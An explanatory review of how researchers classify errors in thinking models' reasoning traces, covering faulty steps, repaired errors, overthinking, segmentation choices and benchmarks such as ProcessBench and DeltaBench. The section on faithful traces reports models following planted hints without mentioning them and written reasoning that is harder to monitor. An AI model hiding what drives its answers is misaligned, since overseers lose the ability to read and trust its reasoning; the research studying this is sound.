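# How errors in the reasoning of thinking models are classified: faulty steps, wrong answers and overthinking

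## What a reasoning trace is and the separate ways it can fail

A thinking model, also called a reasoning model, is a language model trained to write out extended reasoning before it answers. That written reasoning is called a reasoning trace. Researchers read traces to find where these models go wrong, and over the past few years they have built several schemes for classifying the errors.

Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, describes how a model produces a reasoning trace. The model writes its steps to a scratch pad, and this text then passes back through all the layers of the network to produce the next steps, until the model arrives at an answer. A trace can therefore store intermediate results, including wrong ones, for later use.

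OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) for the length of this reasoning. Anthropic's equivalent guide for the Claude models, *Thinking*, says the model restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons paths that do not work. To label the reasoning, researchers first divide it into steps. A step may be a sentence, a paragraph or something longer, depending on the study.

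Most benchmarks ignore the trace and count only how many final answers match a key. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that developers' announcements and model cards report this kind of accuracy even for tests described as "reasoning" tests. A correct answer gets the same score whether the model memorised it, relied on word associations between the question and the answer, or worked it out. Training often rewards correct final answers in the same way. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* that DeepSeek rewarded its R1-Zero model for correct answers and proper formatting but did not grade the content of the reasoning.

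Grading a model's final answer takes little effort, and in mathematics the result is hard to dispute. But the grade shows only whether the answer is right, not whether the reasoning was sound or whether all of it was needed.

### A worked example

Suppose a model is asked how many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 3, and it writes nine steps and answers 67. The usual method is to count the multiples of 2 and the multiples of 3, add the two counts, and then subtract the number of multiples of 6, which were counted twice.

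| Step | What the model writes | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 50 multiples of 2. | True |
| 2 | There are 33 multiples of 3. | True |
| 3 | Together that makes 83. | True |
| 4 | There are 17 multiples of 6. | False: there are 16 |
| 5 | 83 − 17 = 66. | Correct subtraction of a wrong number |
| 6 | But 6 × 17 = 102, which is over 100, so there are 16. | True, and it withdraws step 4 |
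| 7 | 83 − 16 = 67. | True, and the correct answer |
| 8 | Check: 33 numbers are divisible by neither, and 100 − 33 = 67. | True |
| 9 | Check again: 33 are divisible by neither, so 67. | True, and a repeat of step 8 |

The final answer, 67, is correct, but the trace contains a process error, which is a false or invalid step, whether or not the answer is right. Step 4 is the first error, meaning the earliest step that commits to something false or invalid. Step 5 subtracts correctly but builds on that mistake, so its result is useless. The model fixes the mistake in step 6, which makes it a repaired error, meaning one corrected later in the same trace. Without steps 4 and 5, the trace is still a sound argument for 67. Whether step 5 counts as a second error depends on the marking rules, which differ between studies.

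Steps 8 and 9 come after the answer. Reasoning that continues beyond what the model needed to reach its answer is called overthinking, and when it leaves a correct answer unchanged, as here, it is called verbose overthinking. Step 8 is partly justified, because it reaches 67 by a different route and a model that has just miscounted has some reason to check. Step 9 lacks that justification. Steps 4 to 6 also wasted effort, on making a mistake and undoing it, but a measure that counts only the reasoning after the first correct answer excludes them.

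In a second version of the trace, step 9 is replaced by a step in which the model decides that "from 1 to 100" excludes 100, removes that number from its count of even numbers, and answers 66. This is an answer error and also harmful overthinking, because the model reached the correct answer and then ended on a wrong one. An answer grader gives it the same zero as a model that never came close to 67. Someone who reads the trace can also misjudge the cause. Step 5 produced 66 too, so a reader who stops at the first error will blame the count of multiples of 6. The model had already corrected that count, and its final answer is wrong because it later excluded 100.

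In the opposite case, a model counts 34 multiples of 3 and 17 multiples of 6. Both counts are one too high, but the errors cancel in 50 + 34 − 17, which gives the correct answer of 67. The answer grader gives full marks even though the model never corrected either count.

Real traces sometimes combine right answers with bad steps. Puduppully and colleagues measured how often this happens on artificial grade-school math problems, where the dependencies between quantities were known and a program could check every step. They trained small models (124 million parameters) only on valid traces. On problems of 15 operations, the longest in training, 0.5% of the right answers came with an invalid trace. On problems of 23 operations, the figure was 31.6%. About half of those invalid traces were correct in form and arithmetic but didn't fit the problem, usually because a step used the wrong quantities.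 Little can be inferred about large models from these percentages, but they show that a model can reach right answers through invalid traces even when the task is simple and its training data is clean.

*Reasoning Jury* (2026) used a panel of language models to look for defects in the traces of a full-size model, nemotron-3-super, on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. The panel flagged 4.86 defects per trace when the answer was wrong and 0.99 when it was right. Many such flaws are probably harmless. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 traces that had a correct answer and an error in the reasoning, and in only two did the argument supporting the answer fail in substance. Eight of the errors resembled step 4 above, in that the model made them while exploring or explicitly repaired them.

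### From short solutions to long traces

Researchers scored answers and reasoning separately before thinking models existed. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) tested whether a model needs feedback on its steps or can learn from final answers alone. It measured how often solutions to grade-school word problems had a wrong answer, and how often solutions with a right answer contained an incorrect step. Answer error rates were similar, at 23.5% for a model trained on final answers and 22.3% for one trained to imitate human solutions. But among solutions with a right answer, 19.8% of the first model's had a faulty step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. These last two figures are rough, because their ranges overlap widely depending on whether one or both annotators had to see the error.

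Their annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution and labeled every step from there on "incorrect". A step counted as a major mistake if, among other things, the model could not get from there to the right answer "without undoing that step". This definition allows for a model undoing a step, but the labels took no account of it. In the worked example, steps 4 to 9 would all be labeled incorrect, including the correct answer in step 7. Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI did something similar in 2023, when they collected step labels on a much larger scale and kept the steps of a wrong solution only as far as its first error. This was a reasonable shortcut at the time, because models wrote short solutions and rarely turned back, so one bad step usually spoiled the rest.

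OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, produce long traces in which they backtrack and check their work. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects process reward models, which score a solution step by step and were built for solutions without backtracking. The paper compared two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. One set was free of errors, and in the other the model had made mistakes and corrected them. The best of three process reward models classed 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the repaired ones as correct. For the worst, the figures were 79% and 27%.

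The checking habit also wasted tokens. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open-weight thinking model from Alibaba, for the sum of 2 and 3. It had the answer after 39 tokens but used 901, working the problem 13 times. Researchers disagree about how often a check corrects an error. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), cites some work that found reflection prevents reasoning from collapsing and other work that found it mostly confirms what the model already had. If the second finding is right, steps 8 and 9 are more typical of a thinking model than step 6.

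### Sound traces and faithful traces

All of this concerns the written text, which need not reflect the computation that produced the answer. A trace is sound (many papers say valid) when its steps are correct and fit together. It is faithful, in Nwadike and colleagues' sense, when it reflects the information the model relied on for its answer. A model that had seen the counting problem in training could recall 67 at once and then write out a flawless derivation, and that trace would be sound but unfaithful. If a model really did miscount the multiples of 6 and wrote down 17, its trace would be faithful even though the count is wrong.

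Readers can't tell these cases apart from the trace alone. Nwadike and colleagues suggest changing a step that should matter and checking whether the answer changes too. If the 16 in step 6 is replaced with 15, a model that uses its written count should answer 68. If it still answers 67, it may not have used the written count, or, if it is a thinking model, it may have noticed the change and corrected it.

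In a common experiment, researchers plant a misleading hint in the question. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, did this with 12 open-weight thinking models and collected 10,506 cases in which a model followed the hint to a wrong answer. In 11.8% of these cases, the model mentioned the hint in neither its trace nor its answer. Such rates depend on the scoring method. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared two methods and put overall faithfulness at 69.7% with one and 82.6% with the other.

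Models can also easily give unfaithful reasoning when they use a hint, because they don't need written steps to follow it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, which suggests that traces on hard mathematics would be more faithful. Even then, a trace the model needs may not mean what it appears to mean. Puduppully and colleagues trained some of their small models on traces in which they had scrambled the first 30% of sentences into an unreadable block. On problems with 15 operations, these models answered 75% correctly, compared with 25% for a model trained without traces, even though none of their traces was valid.

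The terms for these errors can also mislead. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over a supplied text, calls a step "unfaithful" if it departs from that text, for instance by bringing in remembered facts. The label refers to a kind of unsoundness, not to what went on inside the model. Of the traces with at least one such step, 49.5% still reached the right answer.

The gap between a model's written reasoning and its computation became a subject of public argument in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to Kahn, part of the network passes its output through the same block of layers several times without producing text, so some of the reasoning is never written out. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Sebastian Raschka, who writes on machine learning, pointed out that reusing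 layers does not by itself suppress a visible trace, and that a larger model would also do more computation between written tokens. Whatever the cause, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Who can read the raw trace

Outsiders cannot read the reasoning traces of many leading models. Anthropic's guide, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2 of November 2026, states that no setting returns the raw reasoning. Developers can request a summary written by a different model, and the newest models return an empty field unless they do. OpenAI also withholds the raw tokens and offers summaries, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes summaries of the model's "raw thoughts". Access has narrowed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return a summary, according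 to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*.

One motive for withholding reasoning traces is to stop competitors from training their own models on them, a practice known as distillation. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, of 20 November 2026, also presents this as a safety matter and argues for protecting exact reasoning traces on cybersecurity grounds. Some outsiders do have access to raw traces. Puduppully and colleagues note that in August 2026 the evaluator METR published an analysis of raw traces from a large group of interacting agents.

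A summary of a reasoning trace is a poor substitute for the full trace when classifying errors. A fair summary of the worked example might read "added the multiples, corrected for the overlap and got 67", which omits the first error, its repair and the repeated check. Developers using a closed model can still see how many tokens they are paying for, so they can tell that it reasoned at length, but not where it first reached the answer. Chen and colleagues studied QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 because the thinking of both is visible. Most research on traces relies on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, for the same reason.

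## Deciding what counts as an error in a long trace

Listing the errors in a raw trace requires deciding where one step ends and the next begins, and then which steps count as wrong. The steps in the counting example were easy to separate because they were numbered, but a real trace is running text. *TRACES* (2026) surveyed the ways researchers divide traces and found no agreement on what a step is.

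### Cutting the trace into steps

A program can find sentences by their punctuation, and a label on a sentence identifies one exact claim. But in mathematics a single inference often takes several sentences, none of which is right or wrong by itself. Other sentences have two functions. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) splits "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" in two because the first half states a result and the second only states a plan. Splitting traces this finely produces many units to label. On problems from the AIME competition, the traces of Alibaba's QwQ-32B averaged 456 units each.

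Paragraphs seem to be the most common choice of unit. They are easy to find, because thinking models put blank lines between thoughts without being told to, and they are usually coherent. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sorted paragraphs into 17 kinds of mental process, such as deduction or self-monitoring, and 82.2% of them fitted exactly one kind. Splitting 100 traces by sentence instead produced 1.63 times as many units and broadly the same patterns. A paragraph therefore tends to do one kind of thing, but this is less helpful for labelling errors, because a paragraph that only calculates can still contain four calculations, one of them wrong.

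Models also place blank lines erratically. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, found that some solutions had so many breaks that the steps were fragments, while others packed several inferences into one block. They removed all the line breaks and had a language model insert new ones. The model altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of solutions, which is acceptable when a solution has only eight or nine steps. *Reasoning Jury* rejects this method for long traces, because a model puts the boundaries in different places on each run and may rewrite the text. The paper instead splits a trace at a blank line only if the text before it ends in a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, which works better for code and runs of algebra. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) has a model place a boundary at each change of mental operation,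 with an instruction in capital letters to keep the text verbatim. Yang and colleagues trained a model to mark its own boundaries as it reasons.

Some researchers prefer larger units. DeltaBench, a 2025 benchmark of long traces, uses sections that each complete a subtask. Annotators give far fewer labels and see each attempt together with its outcome, but the labels no longer show exactly where an error occurs. In the counting example, steps 4 to 7 would form one section, "subtract the overlap", which contains a false count, corrects it and ends on the right number. A single label would have to either ignore the false count or mark the whole section as wrong despite its correct result.

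For questions that draw on several documents, the unit can be a hop, which is a move from a fact in one document to a fact in another. A model asked where a film's director was born needs one hop to find the director and another to find the birthplace. The question fixes the number of hops, so an annotator can spot a missing or extra one, which is much harder with paragraphs. This unit doesn't work for problems without that structure, such as the counting problem, and it leaves the reasoning within each hop unexamined.

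The choice of unit changes the error count. If the model had written steps 4 and 5 of the counting example as one paragraph, an annotator would find one faulty unit instead of two. Per-step error rates therefore cannot be compared between studies that use different units.

### Which steps count as wrong

Under most definitions, a model that tries a substitution, finds that it leads nowhere and drops it has made no mistake. *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a physics study, exempts this kind of exploration, although the annotators in its pilot disagreed about it more than about anything else. False claims made during exploration are harder to classify. If the model dropped the substitution only because it made an algebra mistake, the study counts that mistake as an error, but a labeller who removes abandoned branches before looking for errors will never see it. It makes sense to count such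 mistakes when assessing how reliably the model reasons, and to ignore them when assessing only whether the answer has sound support.

Some false statements are deliberate. To prove that no perfect square has the form 4*n* + 3, a model may suppose that one does and derive a contradiction. An annotator who marks every false statement as an error would reject a valid proof. Lee and colleagues label such suppositions "assumption" and treat the steps that depend on one as valid only within its scope. They automatically labelled 1,260 traces from five models, two of them not thinking models, and found 161 proofs by contradiction and 2,514 instances of a model working through alternatives by assuming one at a time. They argue that annotators should judge such passages by whether the assumption was plausible or the search covered every case, and they note that few people have tried. A model can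 still make ordinary errors when it reasons from an assumption. A step may not follow from the assumption, or the model may later treat a conditional result as established.

The rules conflict on whether a missing justification counts as an error. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* does not count a plausible claim as false merely because the model omitted its proof. Zheng and colleagues counted a missing justification as an error if it was necessary and its absence affected the validity of the solution. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, were stricter and gave no credit for "X follows from Y" unless the model had adequately supported Y. They were marking competition proofs, where the model has to produce the argument itself. The same standard would mark many harmless shortcuts as errors if it were applied to a thinking model's private working.

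Some steps are wrong only because an earlier step was wrong. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, separate these from new mistakes. For each step, they identify its premises, the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify it. A step with a fault of its own, such as a miscalculation, is a native error. A valid step with at least one incorrect premise is an accumulation error. A step is correct only if it is valid and all its premises are correct. In the counting example, step 5 is an accumulation error because its only fault is the false count it takes from step 4. Step 7 comes after a mistake but is still correct, because it relies on steps 3 and 6, which are both true.

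Mukherjee and colleagues studied short solutions to school and competition problems. Language models identified errors more accurately, by 6 to 16 percentage points, when they checked each step only against its premises instead of against everything before it. Pandit and colleagues mark any step derived from a mistake as incorrect, without distinguishing it from a new mistake. Their count of 780 incorrect steps out of 1,860 therefore combines the two.

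When a model repairs an error, annotators have to decide how to label both the faulty step and the steps after the repair. Yang and colleagues wrote two rules for the steps that follow an error. Under "error propagation", a step that builds on the mistake is incorrect. Under "error cessation", a step that corrects the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach is correct.

The faulty step stays incorrect under these rules, but a common automatic method often labels it correct. In that method, a model continues the solution several times from a given step, and the step counts as correct if any continuation reaches the right answer. A thinking model may repair a faulty step and still reach that answer. The method can also label a correct step incorrect when the model fails to finish the solution from there. Yang and colleagues labelled 1,000 solutions this way with two different models, and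 the two sets of labels matched on only 79% of steps. The match was worse for longer solutions. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a model judge to read the continuation and label the current step incorrect if it finds a correction of a flaw in that step.

### The counting example under three rules

Different combinations of these decisions can produce very different error totals. The table applies three rules to the three traces from the worked example: the nine-step trace, the version in which step 9 wrongly excludes 100, and the trace with two miscounts that cancel. The last trace has five steps: 50 multiples of 2, 34 multiples of 3, a sum of 84, 17 multiples of 6, and 84 − 17 = 67.

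| Rule | Repaired miscount, answer 67 | Later mistake, answer 66 | Cancelling miscounts, answer 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First error only | 1 (step 4) | 1 (step 4) | 1 (step 2) |
| All errors, including inherited ones | 2 (steps 4 and 5) | 3 (steps 4, 5 and 9) | 4 (steps 2 to 5) |
| Errors in the final derivation only | 0 | 1 (step 9) | 4 (steps 2 to 5) |

The final derivation consists of the steps that the answer depends on. In the nine-step trace, those are steps 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7, and all of them are true.

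Labeling only the first error does not distinguish the three traces, and in the middle one the label falls on the miscount that the model later repaired. Counting all errors gives the fullest record of how the model worked, but it makes the harmless trace look faulty. The final-derivation rule separates the sound argument for 67 from the unsound one. But applying it requires working out which steps the answer depends on, which is itself a research problem in a trace of several hundred steps.

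### ProcessBench and its successors

ProcessBench, published by Alibaba's Qwen team in 2024, uses the first-error rule. A model judge receives a mathematics problem and a solution divided into numbered paragraphs, and it must identify the earliest paragraph with an error or report that there is none. Zheng and colleagues chose the earliest error because they considered it debatable whether the steps after it count as correct. For example, if a model finds *x* = 2 when *x* is actually 3, the algebra in its next lines may be valid even though it uses the wrong value.

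Zheng and colleagues collected 3,400 solutions by twelve open-weight models of the Qwen and Llama families. Experts with doctoral-level mathematics labelled them after an examination and a tutorial. The experts hesitated so much over the harder problems that they were given reference solutions to consult. Three experts labelled each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. Zheng and colleagues dropped about 30% of solutions because no three of the five experts agreed on which paragraph, if any, contained the error. Among the remaining solutions, the first three experts had all agreed on only 47.8% of the faulty solutions to the hardest problems, compared with 95.9% of the clean solutions to the easiest.

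A judge's score is its F1, here the harmonic mean of two accuracies. The formula is F1 = 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the share of faulty solutions for which the judge names the right paragraph and *b* is the share of clean solutions it passes. A judge that passes everything has *a* = 0 and *b* = 100%, so its F1 is 0, while a plain average would be 50%. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9, QwQ-32B-Preview 71.5 and GPT-4o 61.9. The best process reward model scored 56.5.

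The labels also showed how often a right answer came with a faulty solution:

| Source of problems | Level | Right answers with an error in the solution | Average steps per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 3.5% | 5 |
| MATH | Competition | 18.8% | 6 to 7 |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 32.2% | 9 |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 51.8% | 7 to 9 |

The rise with difficulty held for every model that wrote solutions. The level of the last figure is harder to interpret, because the experts did not record whether each of those 259 solutions contained a false statement or merely skipped a justification.

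The percentages also don't apply to thinking models, because none of the twelve models was a thinking model and their solutions were short. Chen, Wu and colleagues counted 177,687 paragraphs in 931 traces on AIME problems, or about 190 per trace. In a trace that long, a model has many more chances to make errors and recover from them, and the first error may no longer matter by the time it answers.

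ProcessBench is still in use, and *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reported scores on it in September 2026. Several newer benchmarks also label steps. According to *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026), PRMBench (2025) tests whether judges catch redundant steps as well as invalid ones, and whether they notice problems such as missing conditions. Pandit and colleagues object that PRMBench's errors are artificial because a language model inserted them into correct solutions. *LSR-Ben* (2026) extends step-level testing to logic and science and reports which types of error the judges miss.

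For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write proofs for 80 recent olympiad problems. Experts spent more than 500 hours marking every step of 200 proofs. GPT-5 was the best at identifying the first error, with a score of 69.7. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 37.3, though it had scored 78.3 on ProcessBench. The weaker judges failed mostly by marking nearly every step as correct. All three models that wrote the proofs were thinking models, but the experts marked only the finished proofs, which average nine steps, and not the reasoning behind them.

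Researchers have studied the traces themselves less. In addition to DeltaBench, there is a test set by Yang and colleagues of 800 solutions from a model trained to reflect and backtrack, labelled by o1 and by people. Their process reward model, trained on labels that followed the propagation and cessation rules, had an F1 of 0.828 for individual steps, compared with 0.768 for the best competitor. If the test labels follow the same rules, that may explain some of the lead.

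### An error pipeline for quantum field theory

Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran into most of these difficulties in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a thinking model with 7 billion parameters, on physics problems with checkable answers, and wanted to know which kinds of error the training removed. Before training, the model's traces averaged about 7,100 tokens and 24 explicit self-corrections, such as "Wait, no".

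They first gave a strong language model, acting as judge, the whole trace and a correct solution, and prompted it to identify the errors. This failed on traces of more than 10,000 tokens. The judge often flagged an abandoned branch instead of the derivation that led to the wrong answer. Next they had the judge check one line at a time, but it could not determine whether a line was right without the surrounding derivation. Lines were also a poor unit, since one inference might span several lines and one line might hold several operations. They also tried a separate list of error types for each problem. These lists captured the typical mistakes, but the results could not be added up across problems.

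Long lists of error types led the judge to label the same error differently from one run to the next. When experts reviewed these changes, they often found both labels equally valid, which suggests that the categories overlapped and that a better judge would not have helped much. Woodward and colleagues cut the list to four types: factual, mathematical, logical and executional. Executional errors are mistakes in turning a derivation into the code that each problem required.

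The pipeline they settled on has three stages, all run by gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

1. The model divides the correct solution into logical steps. It only chooses the boundaries, so it cannot distort the text.
2. It reduces the trace to a similar list. If the trace is long, it first deletes filler, abandoned approaches and all but the last version of any repeated reasoning. Then it marks the logical steps in what remains, usually 5 to 15 of them. It may delete but not rewrite, because a summary could silently correct the mistake that the researchers are looking for.
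3. It compares the two lists, matching equivalent operations even when their order differs. It gives each error a type and a severity, and names the type most responsible for the wrong answer. It also compares the two pieces of code side by side, because it frequently missed bugs without this.

This is in effect the final-derivation rule. In the version of the counting example that ends on 66, the pipeline should delete the miscount of the multiples of 6 and report only the exclusion of 100. On the 20 problems that improved most under reinforcement learning, factual errors fell from 0.59 to 0.37 per wrong attempt. That count includes only errors that survived into the final derivation, and the model may have made and corrected others. If the judge mistakenly deletes a branch that the answer rested on, any error in that branch also goes uncounted. Woodward and colleagues did not formally compare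 different prompts for this stage.

Woodward and colleagues checked the pipeline against a stronger model. On 52 wrong attempts at seven problems, they replaced gpt-oss-120B with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the third stage, and then in both the second and third. Each of the three versions found between 155 and 167 errors, of which 43% to 52% were mathematical and 10% to 17% factual. They call this satisfactory for totals but concede that the labels on individual problems are noisy. The totals can also be similar even if the versions disagree about which steps were wrong. Judges can disagree about the type of error too, even with only four types. If a model writes *y* = *A*/*x* and concludes that *x* = *Ay*, one judge may call the error mathematical and another logical.

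## The types of reasoning error and how the lists are built

Woodward and colleagues sorted the errors in their physics traces into four types. Other studies use between three and 23 types, under various names, but most lists include roughly the same errors. The table illustrates the common types with the counting problem.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the problem | The model answers a different question. | It counts the numbers divisible by both 2 and 3, and answers 16. |
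| Missing or misused knowledge | The model lacks a fact or rule, or recalls it wrongly. | It recalls the rule for overlapping sets as "add the overlap" and answers 99. |
| Invalid inference | A conclusion does not follow from its premises. | Every multiple of 6 is even, so it concludes that every even number is a multiple of 6. |
| Calculation slip | The operation is right but the result is wrong. | It writes 83 − 16 = 77. |
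| Failed self-check | The model checks a false result and accepts it, or rejects a true one. | To check its count of 17 multiples of 6, it works out 6 × 17 = 102, and it keeps the 17. |
| Fault of summary or format | The model reaches the right result but reports it wrongly. | It works out 67 and answers 76. |

One error can fit several types. The answer 99 comes from 50 + 33 + 16, and someone who sees only that line cannot tell whether the model misremembered the rule, reasoned badly about the overlap or wrote a plus sign by accident. Choosing a type therefore often means guessing the cause. The guess is more reliable if the model first stated its rule in words, though that rule may not be what produced the number.

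Failed self-checks are also hard to classify. A model that miscounts and then accepts the wrong count when checking it has made two errors, and an annotator who can assign only one label has to decide which matters more.

### Flaws inside a step and between steps

Each error in the table occurs within a single step, but readers can find other faults only by comparing steps. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* separates "step internal flaws", where a step is itself wrong, from "step-wise flaws", where each step may look valid but the model has left out a necessary step or added redundant ones.

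Suppose a model writes that there are 50 multiples of 2 and 33 multiples of 3, and that the answer is 67. All three statements are true, but the step that subtracts the overlap is missing. Step 9 of the original trace, which repeats the check in step 8, is also true. A judge that only checks whether each statement is true would pass both traces.

A judge needs some idea of what a complete solution contains to notice an omission. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* therefore generates five traces for each problem and compares them. A step that appears in only one trace may be wrong or redundant, while a step missing from only one trace was probably omitted there. The paper acknowledges that this comparison fails when most of the traces share a mistake.

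The paper calls omission "underthinking", a term that elsewhere means abandoning a promising line of reasoning before following it through. A model can do either without the other. It may skip an obvious step in an approach it completes, or abandon a good approach and then write out a different one in full.

### DeltaBench

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, introduced DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 long traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Of these, 562 are on mathematics, 373 on programming, 154 on physics, chemistry or biology, and 147 on general reasoning, such as logic puzzles. The average trace has 4,418 tokens and 16 sections. Annotators with master's or doctoral degrees in the relevant subjects worked through the traces section by section, at a cost of about $15 per trace. They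 gave each section four labels:

- **Strategy shift:** whether the section introduces a new method.
- **Usefulness:** whether it helps to lead to the right answer.
- **Correctness:** whether it contains an error. If so, the annotator also records the first faulty step, an explanation and a correction.
- **Reflection:** whether the model reflects on its work in this section, and whether the reflection is correct.

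Separate labels suit long traces. In the counting example, steps 4 to 7 form a section that includes a miscount and its repair. An annotator can mark this section as useful and as containing both an error and a correct reflection.

From the annotations, He and colleagues drew up a list of 23 types of error in 8 classes.

| Class | Types |
|---|---|
| Understanding | Misunderstanding the problem; misunderstanding a concept |
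| Knowledge | Facts; theorems; definitions |
| Logical | Strategy; reasoning; premises; consistency |
| Calculation | Arithmetic; formulas; parameters; units |
| Programming | Syntax; functions; data types |
| Formal | Symbols; formatting |
| Completeness | Omitted boundary cases; insufficient reflection; inadequate summary |
| Special cases | Hallucination; redundancy |

Some of the types are hard to tell apart. Misapplying a theorem counts as a knowledge error, but misapplying a formula counts as a calculation error. Misunderstanding a basic concept and misunderstanding a definition also fall into different classes. With so many similar types, the label for an error can easily change from one reading to the next, as Woodward and colleagues found with their long lists.

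The mix of errors varied by subject:

| Subject | Most common errors, as a share of all errors |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | Reasoning 25.3%, understanding 15.7%, calculation 15.4% |
| Programming | Reasoning 21.5%, formal 16.7%, understanding 12.6%, programming 11.8% |
| Physics, chemistry and biology | Understanding 20.4%, knowledge 17.3%, reasoning 17.3% |
| General reasoning | Reasoning 43%, understanding 19% |

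The mix of errors also differed between models. Reasoning errors made up 22.7% of DeepSeek-R1's errors and calculation errors 3.1%, whereas calculation errors made up 17.9% of QwQ-32B-Preview's. Basic mistakes in calculation, syntax and format made up about 25% of QwQ's errors and 23% of Gemini's. These are shares of each model's own errors, so they do not show which model makes basic mistakes more often. A model with poor arithmetic will still have a low share of calculation errors if it makes far more reasoning errors.

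For DeltaBench, He and colleagues looked for traces that were likely to contain errors, so its figures also don't describe thinking models' traces in general. They used programs and model judges to screen a larger pool, in which 58% to 72% of the answers were right, depending on the subject, and sent annotators the traces that seemed to have gone wrong.

This matters for the paper's two figures about wasted reasoning. The first is that 67.8% of reflections were useless. He and colleagues call a reflection effective if it leads to the right answer. By that standard, if a model correctly confirms a sound step but goes wrong much later, the earlier check counts as useless. They included right as well as wrong answers in this analysis, which should reduce the distortion, but the measure still mixes the quality of a check with whether the whole trace reaches the right answer.

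The second figure, that 27% of sections were redundant, is what remains after the 73% that annotators marked as useful. It covers every section that did not help to reach the right answer, including sections that repeat a finished check and sections in which the model pursues a mistaken idea for the first time. The share that only repeated earlier reasoning must therefore be smaller than 27%.

DeltaBench also tests judges, which must find every faulty section in a trace. The best judge, GPT-4 Turbo, had an F1 of 40.8%. F1 here is the harmonic mean of recall (the share of faulty sections that the judge flags) and precision (the share of flagged sections that are faulty), averaged over traces. GPT-4 Turbo's recall was 57.2% and its precision was 37.4%, so most of the sections it flagged were not faulty. The thinking model o1-preview scored 27.0%, below the small GPT-4o mini at 37.8%, and the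 best process reward model scored 29.2%.

These judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are probably much better. *Reasoning Jury* reports a score of 83.9 for GPT-5.4 on Hard2Verify, the set of olympiad proofs, although that benchmark uses a different measure and tests judges on finished proofs. In DeltaBench, most judges were best at spotting calculation errors and worst at spotting errors of strategy. DeepSeek-V3, for example, scored 36% on calculation errors and 23% on strategy errors. If a judge with this gap, even one with higher scores, counts the types of error in a set of traces, strategy errors will look rarer than they are.

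### Lists made for code and medicine

DeltaBench's list covers several subjects, but other researchers have made lists for a single task. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) asked four thinking models (DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4) to predict what a program outputs for a given input. They used 427 Python programs with 12 inputs each, some of them invalid. Accuracy ranged from 85% to 98%, depending on the model and the kind of input.

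The task suits error analysis because running the program shows its actual state at each point. Three of the researchers read every trace that ended in a wrong output. They recorded where it first departed from the program's real behaviour and why the trace as a whole failed. About half of these first departures occurred at basic statements, such as variable assignments. The researchers then grouped the failures into nine categories by open card sorting, in which people sort cases into piles by similarity and name the piles afterwards. The shares below cover the roughly 1,400 failures on valid inputs.

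| Category | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 48% | Works out 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 |
| Indexing | 9% | Runs through a loop whose range is empty |
| Misreporting the final output | 8% | Builds "aaayyyaba" and reports "aaayyyaab" |
| Skipping statements | 8% | Leaves out updates to a value inside a loop |
| Lack of verification | 7% | Treats 2,639 as prime without checking (it is 7 × 13 × 29) |
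| Misreading the input | 7% | Gets the length of a string wrong |
| Control flow | 6% | Judges a false "if" condition to be true |
| Misjudging a built-in function | 4% | Gives the wrong value for an MD5 hash |
| Hallucination | 2% | Claims that the program would exceed a time limit |

Most of these categories describe what went wrong in the simulated program, which a reader can check by comparing the trace line by line with the real run. Two are harder to assign reliably. Inventing a large number instead of calculating it counts as hallucination, and calculating it incorrectly counts as a computation error, but the trace may show only the wrong number. "Lack of verification" could apply to almost any failure, since a careful check would have caught most of them.

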